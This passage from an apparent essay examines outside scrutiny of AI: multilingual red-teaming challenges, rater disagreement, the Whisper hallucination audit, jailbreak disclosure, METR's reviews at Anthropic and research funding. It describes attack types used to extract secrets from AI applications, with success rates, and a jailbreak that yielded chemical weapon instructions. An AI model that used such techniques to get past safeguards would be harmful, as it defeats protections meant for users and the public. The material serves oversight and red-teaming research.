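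The gap between 49% and 67% is weaker evidence that models are less safe in other languages. Both figures are shares of what participants chose to flag, and nobody counted the harmless responses they passed over. IMDA's associates graded the English answers, while each country's annotator graded those in regional languages. IMDA acknowledges that people had different ideas of what counted as bias. Participants may also have been better at provoking bias in the language they knew best. Some prompts forced the model to choose between two groups, and it may simply have chosen whichever came first. IMDA treats the results as only indicative for reasons like these.

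A second challenge, in January 2026, avoided several of these problems. More than 80 people from 14 countries tried to extract secret text from simulated AI applications, in seven tasks in English and the same seven in a regional language. No one had to judge whether a response was harmful, because a participant either submitted the right secret or didn't. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) also calculated success as a share of all attempts:

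| Type of attack | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Phrasing that hides what the user wants | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Unusual characters or encodings | 21.6% | 52.5% |
| Appeals to authority, politeness or local custom | 37.6% | 26.3% |
| Presenting the request as part of another task | 46.3% | 47.3% |

The regional-language applications were clearly weaker against two types of attack, about equal against a third, and stronger against appeals to local custom. The last result is surprising, since cultural knowledge ought to help attackers most there. Vietnamese participants solved their easy tasks within half an hour, but their Vietnamese prompts did not work nearly as well on applications in other regional languages. A developer therefore can't assume that testing in one Asian language covers the rest.

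The underlying models were Google's Gemma 3 and a version of it adapted for South-East Asia, both fairly small and open-weight. The figures show that safeguards in the same application can differ greatly between languages, but they do not measure the difference in the strongest commercial models.

### Whose judgement of harm goes into training

The participants in Singapore disagreed about what counted as biased, as do the people developers pay to rate models' answers during training. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured how much raters' backgrounds affect their ratings and whether the differences also appear in a model trained on those ratings.

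Researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through an online platform. Each person read five responses to prompts about gender and rated them on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The responses came from a model without safety filtering, so that people would see many bad ones. Raters gave different scores to the same response in about 85% of cases.

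Men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did. For emotional awareness, conservatives rated them 27% higher than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher than White participants did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered ratings, so they presumably describe changes in the odds of a higher score, not differences in average scores. People within each group also disagreed a lot. Agreement on toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 in every group, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A rater's gender or politics is therefore a poor guide to how they will judge any one response.

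Ali and colleagues then trained seven small models separately on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 points lower for toxicity, on a scale of 100, than models trained on men's. Emotional awareness was 4.9 points higher after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 4.6 points higher after training on White participants' ratings than on Black participants'. Conservatives and Black participants had given higher marks for emotional awareness, and training changes a model less when raters find most responses acceptable.

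How the researchers combined the ratings made a bigger difference than whose ratings they used. These are the reductions in toxicity, again in points, compared with the untrained models:

| How the researchers handled disagreement | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | 24.2 |
| Averaged the ratings of each response | 22.9 |
| Took the majority's rating | 15.8 |
| Picked one rating | 14.6 |
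| Kept only responses on which everyone agreed | 3.9 |

Majority voting did badly partly because it threw away most of the data. Averaging is a fairer comparison, because it also reduces several opinions to a single rating, and it still did much better. If one person in three finds a response very offensive, the average partly reflects that opinion, while a majority vote discards it. A company could recruit a varied set of raters and lose most of the benefit by using majority voting, without the raters knowing it had done so.

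The paper concludes that inclusive methods improve safety, but its evidence for this is weaker than its evidence that raters differ. Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the trained models for toxicity. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but its standard is only one of those in dispute, so a lower score can't settle who is right if men and women disagree about what is toxic. The sample also covered only two countries and included too few conservatives, older people and gender minorities, and all the prompts concerned gender. The paid raters were outsiders only in a limited sense, because they scored responses on five qualities that the researchers had chosen.

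Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, argues that this last problem is common, because people can supply thousands of labels without any power over the categories. He describes a project on AI-generated images of public spaces in which residents did help write the categories. Participants suggested 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, such as safety and comfort. Participants then compared pairs of images, and the training method turned their comparisons into majority preferences. Many had answered that neither image was better. That could mean they disagreed with each other or that the images couldn't show what mattered, but training a model to prefer one image loses this distinction.

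### Invented sentences in medical records

Some failures are visible only to people who use a system for real work. Doctors increasingly use speech-to-text software to write up consultations. François and colleagues mention research that found racial commentary and violent language in the resulting health records, as well as the imaginary treatments already described. Much of the concern is about Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022 and that anyone can download and build on.

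Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) audited the transcription system Whisper in *Careless Whisper*. They used 13,140 short recordings from an archive of interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and a comparison group without it. Invented text tends to change between runs, so they transcribed the recordings more than once and checked by hand any passages that differed. In 187 recordings, or about 1.4%, Whisper had added whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. In one, a speaker described a boy who was going to take an umbrella, and Whisper added that he had killed a number of people.

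The researchers judged 38% of Whisper's inventions harmful because they described violence, made false claims about people or falsely implied some authority, such as a link to a website. Whisper invented text in 1.7% of recordings of speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of recordings of other speakers. Inventions were more common in recordings with long silences, and people with aphasia pause more. Speech-to-text services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies invented nothing comparable on the same 187 recordings, so the problem wasn't simply that the audio was hard to transcribe. But the researchers had chosen those recordings because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison can't show how often the other services invent text elsewhere.

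An ordinary accuracy test can easily miss invented sentences. Developers usually score speech recognition by the share of words it gets wrong, and one invented sentence in a hundred recordings barely changes that share. Such a sentence matters much more to a doctor. At the rate in the audit, a consultation divided into 100 pieces would contain about one invented sentence, as fluent as the real ones around it.

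In October 2024 the Associated Press reported similar findings from people who worked with Whisper. A researcher studying public meetings had found inventions in eight of every ten transcripts he checked, and a developer had found them in nearly all of the 26,000 he had produced. These figures are much higher than the audit's, partly because a whole transcript covers far more speech than a short recording and so has many more chances to contain an error. They are also personal accounts, without a published method. One of the reporters, Hilke Schellmann, co-wrote the audit, so the two sources aren't fully independent.

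According to the same report, more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems were using a tool from the company Nabla, which had adapted Whisper for medical language. The tool deleted the original audio, for what the company called data safety reasons, so a doctor who doubted a sentence couldn't check it against the recording. The audit tested OpenAI's own service on non-medical recordings, so it didn't measure how often Nabla's version invents text.

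OpenAI's documentation for Whisper had already warned that transcripts could include words nobody had said, and it advised against using the model in high-risk settings. Outsiders estimated how often this happened, showed how bad it could be and provided evidence about which speakers it affected most. Practitioners also knew that hospitals were using the software despite that advice. These contributions were more modest than discovering an unknown hazard, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the tool would need all of this information.

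### Comparing outsiders with a developer's own testers

These cases are strong evidence that outsiders have something to add. They don't show how much outsiders add for a given amount of work, because none compared a developer's staff with a group of outsiders who had the same model, access and number of hours. Twenty employees working for a month might have found most of the 2,702 failures that 2,244 people found.

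A proper comparison would count the hazards that each group found and the other missed, using graders who didn't know which group had sent in each report. It would also weight hazards by severity, since one working method for extracting patients' data matters more than 50 arithmetic errors. The main obstacle is that a company would have to let someone else see what its own testers had found.

The Singapore challenge comes closest to showing the kind of shared blind spot described earlier, since the Indian group's first concern was missing from the standard list. But IMDA compared its participants' findings with a public benchmark, not with Anthropic's or Meta's private tests.

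*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) argues for public testing because in-house teams are too uniform, rely on their employer's own categories of harm and often know too much about what they are testing. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues helped to organise several public exercises, including one in autumn 2024 that was open to any adult living in the United States and enrolled 457 people. Participants were asked to get harmful advice from a meal planner, factual errors from a travel adviser and spoilers from a film guide. The organisers then invited testers from among the 30 highest scorers to examine office software from four companies. This seems a sensible way to combine openness with skill. The paper makes a reasonable case that in-house testing is incomplete, but it does not measure what the companies' own teams had missed.

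### From a report to a repair

A flaw report is useful only if it reaches someone who can fix the flaw. Longpre and Appel (2025) write in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many researchers who find a flaw report it to nobody, or to only one developer, although the same flaw often affects other companies' models. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), written by 34 authors from 24 organisations, including Google and Microsoft, proposes a system for getting reports to those who can act on them.

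Under the proposal, researchers would fill in a standard report that says which system they tested, what went wrong, how to reproduce it and which policy it breaks. For bad outputs, they would also say how often the problem occurs, since a model that fails once in 10,000 tries needs a different response from one that fails every second time. Developers would run a reporting channel, promise not to take legal action against testers who follow the rules, and pay rewards for safety flaws as well as security ones. A new coordination centre would pass each report to every company affected and delay publication to give them time to fix the flaw. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* adds that the framework would track whether and how developers responded.

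Software security has worked in roughly this way for decades. Since 1988 a centre at Carnegie Mellon University has received reports of vulnerabilities, contacted the affected companies and arranged a date for publication. Flaws in AI models are in some respects harder to fix. A programmer can often correct a faulty line of code and check that the fault has gone, but a model retrained to refuse one request may still comply with a slightly different one.

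The reporting form has advanced furthest. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source reporting tool, informed by a survey of 12 existing systems and advice from 49 experts in 32 organisations. After answering at least six questions, a person can prepare one report for several developers and incident databases. Without such a tool, reporting the same flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of form-filling, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). When the tool was released in July 2026, it was still a demonstration, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly from it.

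*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reviewed how the main companies handle jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. In August 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any definite route for reporting them. For jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, both companies required researchers to apply, sign a confidentiality agreement and accept the company's own grading. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting vulnerabilities. Google argues that such programmes are the wrong tool because these problems take long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks with a few examples.

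Both authors have a stake, since they find jailbreaks and Gleave's organisation tests models for several developers. But their description of the companies' terms is specific and easy to check. They single out for praise Anthropic's channel for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit without a confidentiality agreement, publish once the timing is agreed and tell other affected companies. Anthropic set up the channel after the US government reportedly forced it to suspend the model over an alleged jailbreak, so government pressure probably did more to open it than the researchers' proposal.

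In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of dangerous request. He included redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Gleave, who has contacts at most of the companies, reports that developers listen to his organisation but dispute how serious its findings are, decide alone when to act on them and don't guarantee that they will.

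Outsiders can learn little from the public exercises about what developers repaired. The 2023 conversations don't include vendor names, so an outsider can't retest the product that failed. Singapore's second challenge tested different models, and for leaked data instead of bias, so it doesn't show whether anyone corrected the stereotypes found in the first. IMDA planned to turn the first challenge's prompts into a benchmark, which would at least let people run the same prompts on each new model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to publish how long each developer takes to fix jailbreaks.

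## How control of models and computing power favours large developers

A company can usually decide for itself whether to fix a reported flaw, because nobody else has the model, and few others could have paid to train it. Having the model also lets the company choose who examines it, what they see and sometimes what they publish. Spending on chips and staff therefore affects which facts reach regulators, journalists and other researchers.

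### Who can afford to train a model

*The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reports that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. The share of new AI PhDs taking jobs in industry rose from about 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* attributes more than 90% of notable frontier models in 2025 to industry. The two counts use different lists of models, so they don't show a decline from 96%, but in both, universities and governments built only a small share of the models.

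Cost explains much of this advantage. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 each year since 2016, or about 80-fold every five years. If that continued, the largest training runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. Staff made up between 29% and 49% of the cost of the models they examined most closely, so a government that gave universities only chips would still leave them short of staff.

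Companies owned about 80% of the computing power in AI supercomputers in 2025, up from 40% in 2019, according to Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Their data cover only an estimated 10–20% of the world's total. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the research group Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, report that the capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. A university might keep a cluster for about four years, and at that rate quarterly additions would be almost 40 times as large by the end of that time.

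Outside safety research does not always need as much money as these figures suggest. Researchers can find faults in a frontier model without training one, and the Whisper audit needed little more than recordings and a publicly available speech service. For many questions, access to models is harder to get than money.

### What each kind of access lets an outsider check

| Access | What an outsider can check | What stays hidden |
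|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Whether ordinary prompts produce false, biased or dangerous answers | Why they do, and whether the developer has since changed the model |
| Deeper access, such as full reasoning or a version without safety filters | What the model can do when safeguards don't stop it, and whether its reasoning mentions being tested | The model's internal calculations and its training data |
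| Weights | Internal calculations, the effects of further training, and exact repeats of earlier tests | How the developer trained the model and what staff know about it |
| Internal records and staff | Whether public claims match the company's own data, including data on unreleased models | Whatever the company leaves out |

A researcher who has a model's weights but not its training records may be unable to tell whether the model solved a test or was trained on the answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need both the model's internals and documents about how the developer built it. Searching the internals can reveal failures that guessing at prompts would miss.

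A developer can also end a study unintentionally by withdrawing a model that researchers use through a public interface. In March 2023, OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a code-writing model that about 100 papers had used. It later kept Codex available to researchers who applied, but until then nobody could be sure they would be able to repeat those experiments.

For its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR could query the model and see its reasoning for ten business days. METR relied mainly on material Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic could also edit the summary, though METR approved the final text. An evaluator in this position can check whether the company's account makes sense, but has few ways to discover what the company left out.

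Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the danger that AI agents might cause harm inside the companies themselves. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies let METR test internal models and read the models' reasoning. They could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control over the rest.

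### Rules about testing and talking

Most researchers have no such agreement and use models as ordinary customers. Terms of service commonly forbid customers from bypassing a model's safeguards, which many red-teamers try to do. When the artist Reid Southen showed that Midjourney's image generator could closely reproduce frames from films, the company apparently banned his account, and then two more he opened to continue the work.

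In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked developers to promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find (a legal safe harbor), and not to suspend those people's accounts (a technical safe harbor). Because a company can't easily tell a tester from a criminal by reading their prompts, they suggest letting an independent body vet researchers or giving suspended users a proper appeal. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the idea.

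The second promise probably matters more in practice, since a company can suspend a tester's account in seconds, while a lawsuit takes years. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption from anti-circumvention law for people testing AI models. It reasoned that the obstacles testers described came mainly from companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption wouldn't change. A safe harbor would protect a tester who already has access, but it wouldn't oblige a company to offer deeper access or reply to a report.

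Employees can see the internal records, but agreements with their employer may stop them from talking. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and told them they could lose equity they had already earned if they refused. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed it in Vox, and within a week OpenAI began releasing former staff from it. A California law in force since January 2026 protects some employees of large developers who report catastrophic dangers. It covers people whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another role who noticed a danger might not qualify.

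### METR's two reviews at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in the second half of 2026 is one of the best-documented cases of an outsider getting past these barriers. METR studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. Most of the evidence on this is inside the companies, and if AI systems improve their successors quickly enough, governments and other outsiders may have very little time to react.

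The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on METR's assessment of Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and use of AI. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR as saying that the material also included forecasts for a future model. But METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

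METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the rate were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's progress was 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also reported that AI could not yet contribute highly significantly to the most important parts of training without human involvement.

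Only Anthropic could supply the scores of the unreleased models, which make it hard to believe that progress jumped once and otherwise continued at the old pace. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that it did.

Readers can check much less than METR could. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, METR listed what it had seen but couldn't describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. Governments probably need to know about this finding most, and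 the public has to take it largely on trust.

METR says much of the redacted material was open to several interpretations, so it might not have settled the matter. But other experts can't interpret evidence they haven't seen. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Outsiders therefore still have no independent figure for that split to help them judge the company's priorities.

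Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration of research. Anthropic writes and revises this threshold, and makes the first judgment about whether the company has crossed it. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated version of the threshold among the policy's recent changes. METR's second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

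Part of the disagreement was about wording. The public report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to two and how uncertain the company was. Nobody could have noticed this without reading both versions.

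Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further than the review and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

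METR has criticised Anthropic before, even though it needs the company's cooperation. In May 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and agreed that the risk was very low, but found that the report's evidence did not establish this. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. But METR has acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one member of the November team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict checked this person's work.

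Anthropic's terms for outside evaluators have improved, at least on paper. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that a METR team now had access similar to an employee's. The team's six researchers have company laptops and office space, according to a Ukrainian news report (Syzov, 2026). Anthropic gave up its veto and limited redactions to narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customers' data and model architecture. METR may also say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

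### Why developers hold information back

Anthropic says it does not publish everything relevant to safety because malicious people could use some of it and some of it is commercially sensitive. Security is also a reason to limit access to the models themselves, since each person given access to a model's weights is another person someone could steal them from.

Critics can answer the security argument fairly easily. A developer can let evaluators work on its machines in its offices, as Anthropic has done with METR, without sending them the weights. The risk of publishing dangerous findings is also manageable in most cases. An evaluator can report that a model gives useful help with a biological weapon, and how often, without publishing the instructions.

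Secrecy from competitors is harder to deal with. Anthropic said that its November redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Someone worried about a race to build more powerful AI might support all of these redactions, because publishing a faster way to do research could make the race worse. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and an outsider can't tell which motive decided a particular one. The public would also need the facts that would help a rival most in order to judge how fast AI is improving itself.

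Developers could share sensitive information with a limited group instead of withholding it from everyone. METR has proposed several levels of disclosure, in which companies would share some facts with government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries, according to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*. METR acknowledges that disclosure duties could discourage developers from looking for risks. That seems a serious problem for any rule that covers only what a company already knows, and a reason to require specific tests as well.

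Mowshowitz supports Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks Congress should see the full METR report. He would have preferred fewer redactions, but accepts them if the alternative was no report. That is a reasonable view of a voluntary arrangement, but it shows how weak the evaluator's position is. Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but METR is there at Anthropic's invitation and lacks the legal authority that bank examiners have.

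### How far open-weight models loosen the hold

Researchers don't need an invitation to study an open-weight model, and no company can stop their work by closing an account. How much this helps depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model to have matched its score on a combined index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap grows daily until somebody releases a better open model, so Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. Lags at release have varied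 without an obvious trend. They were 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, scored about as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. Epoch published this in October, before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were available, so the gap may have changed since.

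A lag of three to seven months lets outsiders study most kinds of ability soon after they appear, but not in the same models. A weakness in Claude may be absent from Kimi, and a safeguard that works on one may fail on the other. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the true gap could be larger. The evidence that changed the picture at Anthropic came from private models.

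Even free weights can be expensive to use. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fill 14 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece. Retraining it would need far more. Developers also can't withdraw open weights if a model turns out to be dangerous. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 used security fixes that hadn't yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each.

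Weights also don't reveal how a developer made a model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. The large companies behind many of these releases can also keep their next model closed. Mozilla describes one alternative, a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code. Researchers can trace this model's behaviour to particular training data, which they can't do with most open-weight models. However, the model is less capable than the strongest ones, so what researchers learn from it may not hold for those.

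## How research funding and definitions of safety limit who is heard

Researchers with good access to a model still need somebody to pay their salaries. Funders can change what a field concludes without asking anyone to lie, because they choose who can afford to do more work. A definition of "AI safety" can have a similar effect when governments, conferences and donors use it to decide whose knowledge is relevant.

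### How funding can tilt a field of honest researchers

Suppose an AI system causes a harm, and ten labs each publish one study of it. Five labs use a method that detects the harm 60% of the time, and the other five use one that detects it 20% of the time. On average, four of the ten studies (40%) will report the harm. A company then pays the second five labs to publish three studies each instead of one. The field now produces 20 studies, and on average six of them (30%) report the harm, even though no lab has changed its view or hidden a result.

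The share of studies reporting the harm would keep falling if new labs learned their methods from the most productive old ones. Three-quarters of the studies now come from the second group, so about three-quarters of new labs would adopt its method. If the company tripled those labs' output too, only 24% of the next generation's studies would report the harm. A reviewer who sorted the studies by method would still find the harm reported in 60% of one group and 20% of the other, and could ask which method was better. Anyone who just counted studies, or asked the most published experts, would probably be misled.

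Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, argue that three conditions are enough to produce this effect: researchers use different methods, productive researchers gain influence, and industry can choose whom to fund. Their example is a group of drugs that doctors prescribed to suppress irregular heartbeats, hoping to prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who proposed the idea in 1979, warned that the drugs might make some patients worse. His team judged drugs by whether patients died, which took years to establish, while Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle judged them by whether heartbeats became regular, which took days or weeks.

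Drug companies mostly funded the quicker method. The researchers who used it published a lot, wrote textbooks and sat on the US drug regulator's advisory panels, and other researchers adopted the method even without industry money. In 1989 a large trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, the drugs killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands. Morganroth had held the same views on method before he worked with industry. Winkle changed his approach after noticing a potentially deadly side effect, and the companies cancelled his contracts.

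To check that this didn't depend on unconscious bias, Holman and Bruner adapted Zollman's model of doctors choosing between two treatments. Twenty simulated researchers compare a drug, which works 45% of the time, with no treatment, which works 50% of the time. Each researcher's method makes these rates look higher or lower than they are. A company pays for extra trials by anyone whose method makes the drug look good enough, and newcomers are more likely to copy the methods of productive researchers. The funding never directly alters what a researcher believes. But researchers otherwise ran between 50 and 100 trials per round, and paying for 20 more made the group much less likely to settle on the right answer.

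In the model, the company had no effect when all the researchers used the same method, because it had nothing to choose between. This is awkward for supporters of pluralism, since more varied methods give a sponsor more to choose from. But the model leaves out a large benefit of variety, which is that researchers who use different methods can discover that one method is misleading. Researchers eventually discovered this in the heart-drug case, and several who had taken industry money helped lead the trial.

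Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, object that the simulated company knows in advance which researchers will produce favourable results. In their own model, the company has to learn this as results come in, and it can still push the community towards the wrong conclusion. They also cite reviews which found that industry-sponsored medical trials were more likely to favour the sponsor, although these trials scored at least as well as independent ones on standard measures of quality. The selection of researchers could explain this, but so could other practices that standard checks miss, such as comparing a drug with a badly chosen dose of its rival or not publishing negative results.

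Independent funding can make the problem worse if it rewards output. In the ten-lab example, suppose a public agency has money for 15 more studies after the company has tripled the second group's output. Giving all the money to the labs that publish most lowers the share of studies reporting harm from 30% to 26%, while dividing it equally among all ten labs raises the share to 34%. Holman and Bruner's simulations gave the same pattern, and the community did much better when the agency ignored industry-funded work in judging applicants. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto point out that the agency would have to know which work industry had funded, and researchers don't always disclose their funding. In their model, funding researchers at random counteracted the company's influence. A real lottery would also pay for some poor research, so an agency would probably want to screen out the weakest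 proposals first.

AI researchers face similar choices of method. For example, they can score speech recognition by the share of words it gets wrong, or check transcripts for invented sentences, as the Whisper audit did. A sponsor that preferred the first method could fund labs that already used it, without having to influence them.

### Industry money in AI research

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) checked the published CVs and websites of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto to find out who had ever received a grant or award from one of 14 large technology companies. For many professors, there wasn't enough information to tell, so the last two columns below give the lowest and highest possible shares, assuming that none or all of these professors had received such money.

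| Professors | Funded, among those with known sources | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 29% | 73% |
| Working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 36% | 74% |
| With a recent paper on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 39% | 71% |

If past jobs, internships and doctoral funding also count, 32 of the 33 ethics researchers with enough information had some financial tie to these companies. This measure is very loose, since it would include a summer internship 15 years earlier. Abdalla and Abdalla also found that 10 of 17 commentaries on AI's social effects in *Nature* and *Science* had at least one author with a tie to the companies.

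These figures show that industry money was common at four elite universities, but not that it changed anyone's conclusions, because Abdalla and Abdalla didn't compare what funded and unfunded researchers wrote. They say they can't prove that companies intended to influence academia. The ethics researchers were no more likely to have received company money than AI researchers in general, which gives little support to the idea that companies targeted ethicists.

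Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, counted papers instead of people, examining about 49,800 from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, the last year of data. Between 2018 and 2022, about 51% of papers acknowledged public or non-profit funding, five times as many as acknowledged industry funding. These figures are compatible with the much higher ones for professors, because a professor counts as funded permanently after one award from Google, while a paper counts only if it names the company. Some papers don't acknowledge all their support, so the true share with industry funding is probably higher.

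Gnewuch and Ruas classed 12% of industry-funded papers as highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. Industrial selection would produce this pattern, but it could also arise because companies choose strong researchers or give them more computing power. The data end before most of the growth that followed ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to 2026.

Disclosing industry ties would at least help readers judge research for themselves, but researchers do it inconsistently. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticises an article by Bommasani and colleagues on AI policy for not disclosing that five of its 17 authors, including a vice president at Meta, had business affiliations. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) suggests that journals should audit past papers for undisclosed interests, and that journalists should routinely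 ask scientists about industry funding.

Abdalla and Abdalla would prefer to end or severely limit the financial ties themselves. AI safety researchers would lose a lot if that happened, because working with a company is sometimes the only way to get its data. Under its arrangement with Anthropic, METR receives access but no payment. This is one way to get data without a financial tie, although an evaluator can also depend on access.

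### The few donors behind research on catastrophic risk

Philanthropists paid for much of the early research on catastrophic AI risk. The largest donor has been Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025 and mainly distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In late 2024, Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated that their foundation provided more than half of all philanthropic funding for AI safety.

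This money supported work that few other people wanted to fund. Open Philanthropy gave about $5.5 million in 2016 to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and $55 million in 2019 to start CSET at Georgetown. The US National Science Foundation followed in 2023 with a $20 million programme on safe AI systems, in partnership with Open Philanthropy. If the field had waited for companies or governments to act first, it would probably have had far fewer trained people when ChatGPT made the subject urgent.

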